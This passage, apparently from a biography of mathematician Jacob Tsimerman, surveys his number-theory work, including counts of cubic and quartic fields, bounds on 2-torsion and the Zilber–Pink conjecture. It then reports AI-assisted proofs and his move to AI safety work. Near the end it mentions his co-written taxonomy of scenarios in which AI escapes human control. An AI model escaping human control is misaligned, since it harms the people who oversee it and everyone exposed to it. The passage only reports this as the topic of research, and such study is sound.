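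The second term comes from a thin part of the region, called the cusp, that stretches towards infinity. Further out along the cusp, the range of a shrinks while the range of d grows. Once the range of a lies strictly between −1 and 1, every integer point has a = 0. The form is then divisible by y and does not give a field, so this part of the cusp has volume but no points to count. Bhargava and colleagues therefore cut the cusp into slices, one for each nonzero whole number a, and estimate the points in each slice by its three-dimensional volume. The slices contribute in proportion to a^(−1/3), and

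1 + 2^(−1/3) + … + N^(−1/3) = (3/2)N^(2/3) + ζ(1/3) + an error that tends to 0.

For N = 1000, the sum is about 149.08 and the first term on the right is 150. That term accounts for volume already included in the main term of the count. The constant ζ(1/3) ≈ −0.973 remains and produces the term of order X^(5/6), which is therefore negative.

Imposing the conditions at all primes could still introduce errors larger than the second term. To control them, Bhargava and colleagues replace each ring that is too small with a larger ring containing it. The larger ring has a smaller discriminant, so there are fewer such rings to count. This reduces the error to about X^(13/16).

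Taniguchi and Thorne instead use Shintani zeta functions, which are sums of |Disc|^(−s) over classes of binary cubic forms. The poles of these functions at s = 1 and s = 5/6 give the two terms. The error is about X^(7/9). *Improved error estimates for the Davenport–Heilbronn theorems* (Bhargava, Taniguchi and Thorne, 2021) later reduced it to about X^(2/3).

Taniguchi and Thorne also found that the second term makes some discriminants more common than others. Among the cubic fields with positive discriminant below 2,000,000, 18,058 have a discriminant that leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7, but 14,327 have one that leaves remainder 2. The main term is the same for both remainders, but including the second term gives predictions of 18,063 and 14,277.

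### Quartic fields

Until 2025 no one had found a second term in any degree above 3. Shankar and Tsimerman found one for quartic fields in two papers. The second, Shankar and Tsimerman (2025), in *Secondary terms in the counting functions of quartic fields II*, is the August 2025 result that Quanta Magazine calls "secondary main terms for quartics". It concerns S₄-fields, for which the Galois group permutes the four conjugates of a generator in all 24 possible ways. Let ψ be a smooth function that vanishes outside a bounded interval. Then

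Σ ψ(|Disc K|/X) = C₁X + C₂X^(5/6) + O(X^(13/16 + o(1))),

where K runs over the S₄-fields and the constants are explicit. The formula still holds, with different constants, if one prescribes how finitely many primes factor in K. The number of quartic fields with the symmetry group of a square also grows like a constant times X, but earlier work shows that it has no term of order X^(5/6). The remaining Galois groups occur too rarely to matter, so all quartic fields together have a two-term formula as well.

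The function ψ gives fields near the cutoff a gradually decreasing weight. Shankar and Tsimerman (2025) explain in *Secondary terms in the counting functions of quartic fields* why a sharp cutoff would be harder. The count takes place in 12 dimensions, and the discriminant has degree 12 in the coordinates. Suppose that Q(x)⁶ replaced the discriminant, where Q is a quadratic form in 12 variables. The equation Q(x) = m has around m⁵ whole-number solutions, so the count would jump by about m⁵ as X passed m⁶. This jump has order X^(5/6), as large as the term they want to find.

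The 12 coordinates come from Bhargava's description of quartic rings by pairs of quadratic forms in three variables. Each pair defines two conics in the plane, which typically meet in four points, one for each conjugate of a generator. Having more dimensions than in the cubic case weakens the sieve that selects full rings of integers. The geometric estimates are useful for conditions modulo n up to about X^(1/8) in the cubic case, but only up to about X^(1/24) here. Shankar and Tsimerman split the rings that fail the sieve's condition at a prime p into two groups. For those contained in a larger ring with index p, Fourier analysis gives a small error. The others are so rare that a cruder bound is enough.

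The cusp is also more complicated. In the first paper, they sort the coordinates of each stretched region by whether their range is zero, small or large. They replace sums over large coordinates with volumes and express sums over small ones exactly using zeta functions. They could evaluate the second constant only for families in which conditions at two primes force every field to be an S₄-field. All the integer points deep in the cusp come from other kinds of ring, so these families have no points there. In general, that region does contain points, and they dominate the count.

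In the second paper, Shankar and Tsimerman count the unwanted rings algebraically. They count the quartic algebras that contain these rings, then the rings inside each algebra. They also identify slices of the 12-dimensional space that contain only unwanted points. These slices include every point deep in the cusp. Their earlier method works outside the slices, where they still have to subtract on the order of X^(5/6) unwanted points.

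This leaves two contributions of order X^(5/6). They could not calculate the constants, but they prove that the two contributions cancel exactly. Requiring rings to be smaller than necessary at a prime p would multiply the combined constant by about 1/p. An estimate from the first paper shows that the resulting constant must shrink faster than 1/p as p grows, so the combined constant must be zero. The proof also rules out a term of order X^(5/6) log X, which the general theory of zeta functions allows.

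### Bounding 2-torsion

Cubic fields also carry information about the class groups of quadratic fields. The m-torsion of a class group consists of the ideal classes whose m-th power is trivial. By class field theory, each subgroup of index 3 in the class group of a quadratic field gives a cubic field of the same discriminant. For example, the quadratic field of discriminant −23 has class number 3, and the corresponding cubic field is generated by a root of x³ − x − 1. Davenport and Heilbronn used this correspondence to show that the 3-torsion has 4/3 elements on average for positive discriminants and 2 for negative ones. Bhargava, Shankar and Tsimerman found a second term in these averages too.

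An average does not exclude rare fields with very large torsion. Tsimerman had encountered this problem in his thesis work on Galois orbits. For an individual field K of fixed degree n, let D now be the absolute value of its discriminant and h_m(K) the size of the m-torsion in its class group. The trivial bound on h_m(K) is D^(1/2 + ε), up to a constant, because the whole class group is no larger than that.

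Bhargava, Shankar and colleagues (2017), in *Bounds on 2-torsion in class groups of number fields*, improved this bound for 2-torsion in every degree above 2. The six authors, who include Takashi Taniguchi, Frank Thorne, Tsimerman and Yongqiang Zhao, published the paper in the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society* in 2020. Tsimerman had spoken on the subject in 2016 at a symposium in Bhargava's honour, according to the Fields Institute's *Cheers from down the hall* (2026). Their bound is D to the following power, plus ε:

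| Degree n | Exponent for 2-torsion |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.2784… |
| 5 or more | 1/2 − 1/(2n) |

The saving is therefore 1/10 in degree 5 and 1/20 in degree 10. Before this work, the only improvements on the trivial bound were for 3-torsion in degrees 2, 3 and 4.

The proof assigns a lattice point to each 2-torsion ideal class. If an ideal I represents such a class, then its square is principal, with some generator α. By Minkowski's theorem, the lattice I⁻¹ contains a nonzero element κ such that β = ακ² and all its conjugates have absolute value at most D^(1/n). Then β is an algebraic integer that generates the square of κI, an ideal in the same class as I. Since β determines κI, and therefore the class, the number of 2-torsion classes is at most the number of such β in a box with sides of order D^(1/n).

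To count the algebraic integers in this box, one must know that their lattice is not much longer than the box in any direction. For a cubic field, take a basis 1, v, w with v shorter than w. The product of the lengths |v| and |w| is about D^(1/2). The square of v must involve w, since otherwise 1 and v would span a field of degree 2 inside a field of degree 3. Hence |w| is at most a constant times |v|², and

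|w|³ ≤ constant · |v|²|w|² ≤ constant · D.

So |w| is at most a constant times the box's side length, D^(1/3). A similar argument works in every degree. The box has volume about D and the basic cell of the lattice has volume about D^(1/2), so the box contains at most a constant times D^(1/2) algebraic integers.

That is barely better than the trivial bound. The further saving comes from the norm of β, the product of its conjugates, which is a perfect square up to sign because β generates the square of an ideal. Bhargava and colleagues group the algebraic integers in the box into about D^(1/2 − 1/n) lines, each made up of numbers β − m with m a whole number. Along a line the norm is a polynomial f(m) of degree n, and a square norm gives an integer point on the curve y² = f(m) or y² = −f(m). The determinant method of Bombieri and Pila, from which the Pila–Wilkie theorem grew, shows that at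 most about D^(1/(2n)) of the D^(1/n) points on a line have a norm that is a square up to sign. Multiplying this bound by the number of lines gives the exponent 1/2 − 1/(2n). A separate argument deals with the lines on which f is the square of a polynomial.

### Integral points on elliptic curves

For cubic fields, f has degree 3, so the curves are elliptic curves. Harald Helfgott and Akshay Venkatesh had shown that an elliptic curve of rank r has at most about e^(0.2782r) integral points, up to an arbitrarily small power of its discriminant. The rank is the number of independent rational points of infinite order. By a result of Armand Brumer and Kenneth Kramer, 2^r is at most about the size of the 2-torsion in the class group of the cubic field that f defines. That field is K itself, so the quantity to be bounded appears on both sides:

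h₂(K) ≤ D^(1/6 + ε) · h₂(K)^0.4014,

where D^(1/6) is the number of lines and 0.4014 is 0.2782/log 2. Solving for h₂(K) gives the exponent (1/6)/(1 − 0.4014) ≈ 0.2784. Earlier work on the relation between cubic and quartic fields carries the same exponent over to degree 4.

The better bound on 2-torsion also improves the bound on integral points on elliptic curves. Helfgott and Venkatesh had used the trivial exponent 1/2 for 2-torsion to show that an elliptic curve has at most about Δ^0.2007 integral points, where Δ is the absolute value of its discriminant. Replacing 1/2 with 0.2784 reduces 0.2007 to 0.1117. The theorem also shows that at most about X^0.7784 quartic fields with discriminant below X have the alternating group A₄ as Galois group. This bound is smaller than the error term in the count of quartic fields, which has exponent 13/16.

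### The conjecture on torsion

Mathematicians conjecture that for every fixed degree n and every m, h_m(K) is at most a constant times D^ε for every ε > 0. Proving this for prime m would be enough. Gauss's genus theory proves it for 2-torsion in quadratic fields. If t primes divide the discriminant, the 2-torsion has at most 2^(t−1) elements, and 2^t grows more slowly than any positive power of D. For discriminant −420, which is divisible by 2, 3, 5 and 7, the bound is 8, which is the size of the whole class group.

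In 2017 Bhargava and colleagues listed this as the only combination of degree and prime for which the full conjecture was known. Jürgen Klüners and Jiuya Wang have since proved it for p-torsion in fields whose Galois group has p-power order. Jordan Ellenberg and Venkatesh had reached the exponent 1/3 for 3-torsion in quadratic and cubic fields. *A new pointwise bound for 3-torsion of class groups* (2025) is about bounding 3-torsion in each individual field. *Non-trivial bounds on 2, 3, 4, and 5-torsion in class groups* (2021) improves on the trivial bound for those four values of m, but assumes standard conjectures about L-functions.

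## The Zilber–Pink conjecture and effective bounds

The proof of André–Oort uses bounds on class groups to show that special points have large Galois orbits. The Zilber–Pink conjecture, which is still open, extends André–Oort to points that are not special, where no class group controls the orbit. Even for special points, the general proofs of André–Oort before October 2026 showed that certain sets are finite but gave no way to list their members.

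### Unlikely intersections

A curve and a surface in three-dimensional space usually meet in points, while two curves usually miss each other. In general, one expects subvarieties V and Z of a space S to meet in dimension

dim V + dim Z − dim S,

and not to meet at all if this number is negative. For two curves in three-dimensional space it is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. A given curve can still meet some other curve, and it might even meet infinitely many members of an infinite family.

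Bombieri, Masser and Zannier studied a family of this kind in 1999. One example starts with the curve of points (x, y, z) = (t, t − 1, t + 1) in (C^×)³. Two independent multiplicative relations, such as xy = 1 and x² = z, define another curve. The two curves meet when t is the golden ratio (1 + √5)/2, because then t − 1 = 1/t and t + 1 = t². There are infinitely many such pairs of relations, but by their theorem only finitely many values of t satisfy at least one pair.

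*Degeneracy loci and unlikely intersections in abelian schemes* (2026) traces the general conjecture to this work, to Boris Zilber's work on tori, and to Richard Pink, who formulated it for mixed Shimura varieties. Let V be a subvariety of a Shimura variety S, and let Z be a special subvariety. A component W of V ∩ Z is atypical if

dim W > dim V + dim Z − dim S.

Richard and Yafaev (2024), in *A common generalisation of the André-Oort and André-Pink-Zannier conjectures*, state the Zilber–Pink conjecture as follows. If V is not all of S, every atypical component of an intersection of V with a special subvariety lies in one of finitely many proper special subvarieties of S. If V lies in no proper special subvariety, this means the atypical components are not Zariski-dense in V.

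André–Oort is a special case of Zilber–Pink. Suppose special points are Zariski-dense in V, and let S be the smallest special subvariety containing V. For each special point P on V, the intersection V ∩ {P} has expected dimension dim V − dim S. If V were smaller than S, this number would be negative, so every special point on V would be atypical. By Zilber–Pink, the special points could not be dense in V. Hence V = S, so V is special.

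For hypersurfaces, André–Oort also implies Zilber–Pink. If V has codimension one, V ∩ Z has an atypical component only when Z lies inside V, and that component is Z itself. The first cases that go beyond André–Oort are therefore curves in three-dimensional Shimura varieties.

Tsimerman has worked on this conjecture for much of his career. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) reports that in his only post on X at the time of the award, he wrote that a general proof would make his main research area disappear. A whole community of mathematicians, postdocs and graduate students who work on special cases and look for strategies and analogies would, he wrote, have to find new problems.

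### Curves in a product of three modular curves

Let C be a curve in A₁ × A₁ × A₁, defined by equations with algebraic coefficients. Suppose that it lies in no proper special subvariety and that none of its coordinates is constant. Zilber–Pink predicts that C meets the union of all special curves in finitely many points. On a special curve, one of the following holds:

- Two coordinates equal fixed special points, and the third varies.
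- One coordinate equals a fixed special point, and a modular relation links the other two.
- Modular relations link all three coordinates, so the three elliptic curves are isogenous to one another.

André's theorem for the plane shows that C has only finitely many points with two special coordinates. For the other two kinds of special curve, one can try the four ingredients that proved André–Oort. Suppose that a point of C represents three isogenous elliptic curves without complex multiplication. By Schneider's theorem, their values τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ in the half-plane are transcendental, so one cannot count them as algebraic points. But τ₂ = Mτ₁ and τ₃ = M′τ₁ for some whole-number matrices M and M′, so one can apply the counting theorem to the pairs (M, M′) instead. The pairs of real matrices that relate the coordinates of a point of C in this way form a definable set, and the heights of M and M′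 are at most a power of the isogeny degrees. Ax–Schanuel replaces Ax–Lindemann in this argument, as Pila notes.

The missing ingredient is the lower bound for Galois orbits. Let N be the largest of the isogeny degrees, let d be the size of the point's Galois orbit, and let h be its logarithmic height. The conjugates over the field of definition of C lie on C again and have the same isogeny degrees, so the strategy requires d to be at least a constant times N^δ for some δ > 0. The isogeny theorem of Masser and Wüstholz gives

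N ≤ C₀ · max(h, d)^κ.

It would therefore be enough to bound h by a power of d. Torsion points have bounded height, but on Shimura varieties even the special points have unbounded height. Pila mentions a weaker conjecture on heights that could replace a fixed bound.

The required bound holds if one coordinate is special. Suppose x has complex multiplication with discriminant D, and y and z are related by an isogeny of degree N. Siegel's theorem gives d ≥ c|D|^(1/2 − ε), so |D| is bounded by a power of d. The logarithmic height of x is at most a constant times |D|^ε, and since the point lies on C, the heights of y and z are bounded in terms of the height of x. The isogeny theorem then bounds N by a power of d.

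Philipp Habegger and Pila found a way to bound the height when the coordinates are not special and do not all have the same degree on C. The degree of a coordinate is the number of points of C at which it takes a typical value. On the curve (t, t + 1, t²), the degrees are 1, 1 and 2. The logarithmic height of t² is exactly twice that of t, so the two heights differ by the height of t. If t and t² are j-invariants of isogenous elliptic curves, their heights also differ by at most a constant times log N, apart from smaller terms. This bounds the height of t in terms of log N, and the isogeny theorem then gives the bound on N.

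This argument does not apply to (t, t + 1, t + 2), where every coordinate has degree 1. Christopher Daw and Martin Orr proved the conjecture for that curve by another method, which applies whenever all the coordinates of C tend to infinity together at some missing point. Near such a point, the periods of the elliptic curves involve power series that Siegel called G-functions, and isogenies produce extra algebraic relations between the values of these series. A method of Yves André uses these relations to bound h by a power of d. Georgios Papas has since treated some curves on which certain coordinates tend to special points instead of infinity.

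These theorems leave simple curves untouched. One is the curve of points

(t, 2 + 1/(t − 1), 3 + 1/(t − 2)).

All three coordinates have degree 1. As t tends to ∞, 1 or 2, the coordinates tend to (∞, 2, 3), (1, ∞, 2) or (2, 3, ∞), respectively, and 1, 2 and 3 are not among the thirteen rational special points of A₁. The curve lies in no proper special subvariety, because the only modular relation of degree one in each variable is equality, and no two of the coordinates are equal for all t. Zilber–Pink predicts that the three elliptic curves with these j-invariants are all isogenous to one another for only finitely many t. The first two are isogenous for infinitely many t, including t = (3 ± √5)/2, where they are isomorphic.

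Daw and Orr carried out every step of the strategy for curves in A₂ except a general bound on Galois orbits. They proved the bound for abelian surfaces whose endomorphisms form a quaternion algebra, under a condition on how the curve degenerates.

### Abelian varieties

For an abelian variety B, algebraic subgroups take the place of special subvarieties. *Likely and unlikely ramification of algebraic points on curves* (2026) states the conjecture that if a subvariety V of B lies in no proper algebraic subgroup, then the points of V in algebraic subgroups H with dim H + dim V < dim B are not Zariski-dense in V. Habegger and Pila proved this for curves over the algebraic numbers. In *A Buium–Coleman bound for the Zilber–Pink conjecture for curves inside abelian varieties*, Dogra and Pandit (2026) gave a new proof of finiteness and, for suitably large primes p, an explicit bound on the set of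 points modulo p to which these points can reduce.

According to Pila, OpenAI has announced a full proof of the conjecture for abelian varieties over the algebraic numbers. The most general earlier results came from Habegger's theorems on bounded height. On abelian varieties, unlike on Shimura varieties, the points of V that lie on suitable subgroups have bounded height once certain exceptional subvarieties of V are removed.

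The abelian variety may also vary in a family. For example, each curve y² = x(x − 1)(x − λ) in the Legendre family has points with x = 2 and x = 3. As λ varies, pairs of points on the same curve form a three-dimensional space. The pairs with x = 2 and x = 3 trace a curve in this space, and the pairs in which both points are torsion form infinitely many other curves. Masser and Zannier proved that the points with x = 2 and x = 3 are both torsion for only finitely many λ, and Michael Stoll later proved that no such λ exists.

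*Unlikely intersections with CM abelian varieties in a family* (2026) notes that, for families that really vary, the full conjecture for curves was known only in powers of a family of elliptic curves. It proves a further case, for points in proper subgroups of the family's members with complex multiplication. In October 2026, *Degeneracy loci and unlikely intersections in abelian schemes* described Pink's conjecture for families of abelian varieties as open in general. The Zilber–Pink conjecture for mixed Shimura varieties would imply Pink's conjecture for these families, so it is also open.

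### Points isogenous to a fixed abelian variety

The height problem does not arise when all the abelian varieties are isogenous to a fixed one. Let E be an elliptic curve without complex multiplication whose j-invariant x₀ is algebraic, and consider pairs (x, y) on the line x + y = 1 such that the elliptic curves with j-invariants x and y are both isogenous to E. If the isogeny degrees are at most N, the heights of x and y exceed that of x₀ by at most about a constant times log N. The isogeny theorem therefore bounds N by a power of d, and the counting argument shows that there are only finitely many such pairs.

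This is a case of Zilber–Pink in three dimensions. The triples (x₀, x, y) with x + y = 1 form a curve, and the triples of isogenous elliptic curves lie on special curves.

The general statement is the André–Pink–Zannier conjecture. On A_g, the conjecture is that the points of V whose abelian varieties are isogenous to a given one have a Zariski closure that is a finite union of weakly special subvarieties. The closure need not be special, since the vertical line x = x₀ in the plane contains infinitely many such pairs but no special points. Richard and Yafaev proved the conjecture for Shimura varieties of abelian type, with a generalised Hecke orbit in place of the isogeny class.

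They also formulated a hybrid conjecture that includes both this statement and André–Oort. It allows, for example, pairs in which x is isogenous to E and y is special. They showed that Zilber–Pink implies the hybrid conjecture, and that the hybrid conjecture implies Zilber–Pink for hypersurfaces inside weakly special subvarieties. Their later theorem on hybrid orbits therefore proves those cases of Zilber–Pink for Shimura varieties of abelian type.

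### The distribution of Hodge loci

Klingler extended the conjecture to variations of Hodge structure, where components of the Hodge locus replace intersections with special subvarieties. A component is typical if its codimension in the base equals that of the corresponding quotient Γ′\D′ in Γ\D, and atypical if its codimension is smaller.

For the products E_s × E_t of Legendre curves, each isogeny gives one condition in Γ\D and one curve in the (s, t)-plane. These curves are typical components, and together they are dense in the plane. Gregorio Baldi, Klingler and Ullmo proved more generally that if a variation has a typical component, its Hodge locus is dense in the base.

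They also proved the geometric part of Zilber–Pink, which concerns atypical components along which the Hodge structure varies. Only finitely many of these are maximal, apart from families that can arise when the symmetry group of the Hodge structures splits as a product. The proof uses the Ax–Schanuel theorem of Bakker and Tsimerman to show that an atypical component comes from a smaller symmetry group. The possible groups form a countable set up to conjugation, and the definability of period maps implies that only finitely many occur, because a countable definable set is finite. *Hensel minimality, p-adic exponentiation and Tate uniformization* (2026) recalls a similar theorem for powers of an elliptic curve, in which the atypical components lie in translates of finitely many subgroups.

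Smooth quintic threefolds show how strong this theorem is. Their 101-dimensional period image lies in a space of dimension 5354, where Griffiths transversality allows only a 5252-dimensional subspace of directions at each point. A smaller quotient Γ′\D′ always loses some of the forbidden directions as well as allowed ones. Its codimension in Γ\D is therefore larger than the codimension of its intersection with the period image, so every component of the Hodge locus is atypical. The symmetry group also does not split, so the components along which the Hodge structure varies form an algebraic subvariety with finitely many maximal components, whereas the theorem of Cattani, Deligne and Kaplan gives only a countable union.

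The theorem does not apply to isolated points of the Hodge locus. Proving that there are only finitely many such points requires arithmetic information about their Galois orbits, as it does for curves in A₁ × A₁ × A₁.

### Siegel's constant

Listing the finitely many special points on a non-special curve in the plane of pairs of j-invariants requires a computable bound on their discriminants. Pila identifies two steps in the o-minimal proof that gave no such bound: the counting theorem and Siegel's lower bound for class numbers.

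For an imaginary quadratic field of discriminant D < −4,

class number = √|D| · L(1, χ)/π, where L(s, χ) = Σ χ(n)/nˢ.

Here χ is a Dirichlet character, a periodic function on the whole numbers that satisfies χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n), and L(s, χ) is its Dirichlet L-function. For D = −163 the class number is 1, so L(1, χ) is about 0.246. If L(s, χ) had a real zero extremely close to 1, called a Siegel zero, L(1, χ) and the class number could be much smaller than expected. Siegel considered two cases. If no such zero exists, the class numbers are large. If one does exist, it prevents other L-functions from having such zeros. The constant in the resulting bound, however, depends on the position of a zero that nobody had found or ruled out.

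The class number problem had already shown the difficulty. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there is at most one imaginary quadratic field with class number 1 besides the nine known ones, but they could not bound its discriminant D. Kurt Heegner, Baker and Harold Stark later ruled out this tenth field by other methods. Work by Dorian Goldfeld, Benedict Gross and Don Zagier in the 1980s led to a computable lower bound for all class numbers, but it grows only about as fast as log |D|, while the counting argument requires a power of |D|.

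For curves in the plane, Kühne, and independently Yuri Bilu, Masser and Zannier, found effective proofs. Binyamini and Masser did the same for non-compact curves in Hilbert modular surfaces and in some more general cases. *A uniform effective André–Oort result* (2026) treats hypersurfaces of the form

a₁x₁ᵐ + … + aₙxₙᵐ = b

in products of n copies of A₁. It is the first effective and uniform theorem for a class of subvarieties of arbitrary dimension that can contain special subvarieties of positive dimension.

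Binyamini removed one of the two general obstacles by proving an effective counting theorem for an o-minimal structure that contains all the sets needed for André–Oort. OpenAI removed the other on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one of these papers, which proves that no Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8 and so excludes Siegel zeros. By a theorem of Erich Hecke, L(1, χ) is then at least a computable constant times 1/log |D|, so the class number is at least a computable constant times √|D|/log |D|.

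Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians have since worked through the proof. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), Tao proposed using bounds on the tenth discriminant to explore the new arguments, with AI as an aid to human understanding.

Pila writes that the exclusion of Siegel zeros makes the lower bounds for Galois orbits effective in general. In principle, one can therefore now compute a bound on the discriminants of special points that lie on no larger special subvariety of V, and find these points by a finite search. No such procedure is possible for rational points on arbitrary varieties, since OpenAI has proved that no algorithm can decide whether a given system of polynomial equations has a rational solution.

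### The Riemann hypothesis and the conditional proof

Mathematicians use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for two statements. Cook (2026), in *Progress toward proving the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, uses it for Dirichlet L-functions and calls the statement about zeta functions of number fields the extended Riemann hypothesis. In the literature on André–Oort, the name usually means the statement about number fields, which Klingler, Ullmo and Yafaev assume for CM fields in their proof.

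On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions. The original proof, found with the company's model Claude and written for the proof checker Lean, has about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this proof passed every check, as did a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted five days later.

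The zeta function of an imaginary quadratic field is the product of the Riemann zeta function and L(s, χ). More generally, the zeta function of any extension of the rational numbers with a commutative Galois group is a product of Dirichlet L-functions. The November proof therefore covers all the fields in Edixhoven's argument for products of modular curves, so that argument no longer depends on an unproved hypothesis. CM fields of higher degree usually have non-commutative Galois groups, and then their zeta functions do not factor this way.

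*The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) extended Alpöge's method nine days later to all totally real and CM fields. It carries out its main comparison on abelian varieties with complex multiplication, where it evaluates a period using the averaged Colmez formula, which Tsimerman had used to bound Faltings heights. The theorem proves exactly the hypothesis that Klingler, Ullmo and Yafaev had assumed, so their proof of André–Oort is now unconditional as well.

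A quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which excludes zeros to the right of some line Re s = 1 − δ, would already have been enough for this. On 12 October, Thorner (2026) proved such a statement for every number field in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*. *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook 2026) describes a further improvement from a paper posted on 20 October. The table shows the results up to 1 December 2026.

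| Functions | Region without zeros | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet L-functions | Re s > 7/8 | OpenAI, October |
| Zeta functions of all number fields | Re s > 1 − 1/6000 | Thorner, October |
| Zeta functions of all number fields | Re s > 31/32 | Cureton and Thorner |
| Zeta functions of all number fields | Re s > 0.8749 | Paper posted on 20 October |
| Dirichlet L-functions | Re s > 1/2 | Alpöge with Claude, November |
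| Zeta functions of totally real and CM fields | Re s > 1/2 | Axiom Math, November |

The extended Riemann hypothesis remains open for number fields in general, but neither proof of André–Oort requires it in that generality. Zeta functions do not help with the missing step in Zilber–Pink, because no class number gives the size of the Galois orbit of a triple of isogenous elliptic curves without complex multiplication.

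## The move to AI safety and the people who continue the work

By the time he received the medal, Tsimerman was spending less time on problems such as Zilber–Pink. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he had watched AI with growing concern over the past decade. In July 2025 he co-wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies scenarios in which all or almost all of humanity dies. In some, people use or misuse AI, and in others AI escapes human control.

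Tsimerman was still producing mathematics quickly, posting 11 papers in 2024 and 2025. He spent the 2025–26 academic year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he learned in January that he had won the medal. By July, Quanta Magazine reports, he had shifted his research towards AI safety. He was organising events to prepare mathematicians for AI instead of organising mathematics conferences, and he had stopped taking graduate students. Cohen (2026), in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*, reports that he turned away only students who were not engaging with AI. This fits what Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine, that he did not know what to do with a student "who's not very AI motivated".

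### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős. Erdős conjectured that for every ε > 0, once n is large, any n points in the plane have at most n^(1+ε) pairs at distance exactly 1.

His examples were square grids, which depend on the arithmetic of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The number 1105 = 5 · 13 · 17 is a sum of two squares in several ways, including 33² + 4² and 32² + 9². Each of the primes 5, 13 and 17 splits into two conjugate factors in the Gaussian integers. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2³ = 8 numbers a + bi with a² + b² = 1105, and multiplying these by 1, i, −1 and −i gives 32. A point well inside a large grid therefore has 32 others at distance √1105. Shrinking a grid of n points by that factor gives about 16n unit distances. Using more primes makes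 the multiple of n grow without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. The disproof means that some arrangements have more, since for some δ > 0 there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) unit distances.

Tsimerman thought the conjecture was false and had tried to disprove it himself. In comments published with the result, he wrote that on Boris Alexeev's suggestion he had looked for a counterexample in a varying family of number fields of bounded degree, but had made no progress. He had also thought of letting the degree increase. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that he called OpenAI's result "a really impressive piece of work". A model had solved a problem close to his own expertise that he had been unable to solve.

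He was also using AI in his own research. In an interview before the award, he said that it doubled his productivity, mainly by speeding up the boring parts. He asked it basic questions about fields outside his expertise, and even about Hodge theory, where he still had to look up many of the basics after years of work.

### OpenAI and the University of Toronto

At the press conference on 23 July, someone asked the four medallists what they would do next. Cohen reports that one planned to continue with partial differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI and one had no idea. Tsimerman said he was about to start a job at OpenAI. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that he was joining the company's safety team. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works on safety at OpenAI, publicly welcomed him the same day.

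Tsimerman took a leave of absence from the University of Toronto, though some reports say he gave up his professorship. Cohen and Hemmadi both report the leave, and TOE (2026), a podcast that interviewed him ten days after the award, describes him as leaving academia temporarily. In September Be Giant still called him a professor at the university. However, BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* (2026) describes him as leaving the university, and the podcast notice mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026) mentions his decision to leave his professorship.

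It is less clear whether he still works at OpenAI. Seven weeks after the press conference, he had a second position as scientific director of a new institute. Neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant reports that he has resigned from OpenAI or explains how he would divide his time between the two positions.

### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

In the second week of September 2026, Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which he co-founded. The institute has an initial US$10 million from Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy and associated with the effective altruism movement. It will be in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to the large AI companies and many safety organisations, but is not affiliated with any company or university.

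Hemmadi reports that the institute will bring in up to 30 mathematics faculty members for a semester to learn from and work with the people who develop the most advanced models. The first full research semester begins in January 2027. The institute plans to hold learning seminars, research seminars, working groups and guest lectures, modeled on those of a university mathematics department. Participants will start from existing theories of AI safety, because Tsimerman wants to get the most out of earlier work before adding to it.

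When speed matters, the institute's members will skip peer review and release lecture notes or blog posts instead. Tsimerman told Be Giant that they are not interested in credit, and that he would be "thrilled to be scooped" if someone else made superintelligence safe before the institute opened. In mathematics, by contrast, he says he most loves being the first to solve a hard problem.

Skipping peer review can also leave errors uncaught. His paper on exceptional Shimura varieties needed a correction a year after he and his co-authors posted it, even though specialists had a precise statement to check. Much of AI safety does not yet have such statements, and part of the institute's purpose is to supply them. Its stated aim is to develop "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying the risks of AI.

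### His reasons

Tsimerman gives two reasons for the change, the dangers of AI and the future of his profession. Asked which dangers matter to him, he told Be Giant "all of them", including AI's effects on society and the economy and its use by bad actors. But his priority is what he calls the science of superintelligence. He argues that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligent system safe, and that mathematicians are used to working on unsolved problems.

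He wants to extract what a trained neural network has learned, and how it makes decisions, from the very large collection of numbers that make it up. He also wants to understand how systems of many AI agents behave and to prove that they will not act in unintended ways. He told Quanta Magazine that the stakes call for "a very high level of assurance". A proof could give that assurance only for a mathematical description of the system and a precise definition of the behaviour to exclude. Finding such descriptions may be harder than proving theorems about them.

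Tsimerman (2026) makes the case to a general audience in *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, an essay published in Time at the end of November. He argues that mathematics is critical to understanding the theoretical foundations of a technology in a precise, reproducible and rigorous way. Cohen describes a similar programme, in which he would use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluate AI's progress and understand its decisions. He writes that he is therefore not leaving mathematics.

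At the press conference, Tsimerman said he did not think the profession would continue in its present form. He bases this view on a forecast he gave *Quanta Magazine* in July 2026: "I think AI will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years." He had given the same two-year timeline earlier that year in an interview with the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. OpenAI's October results came less than three months after the press conference, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six weeks later. Both support the forecast, at least for solving problems that have already been posed.

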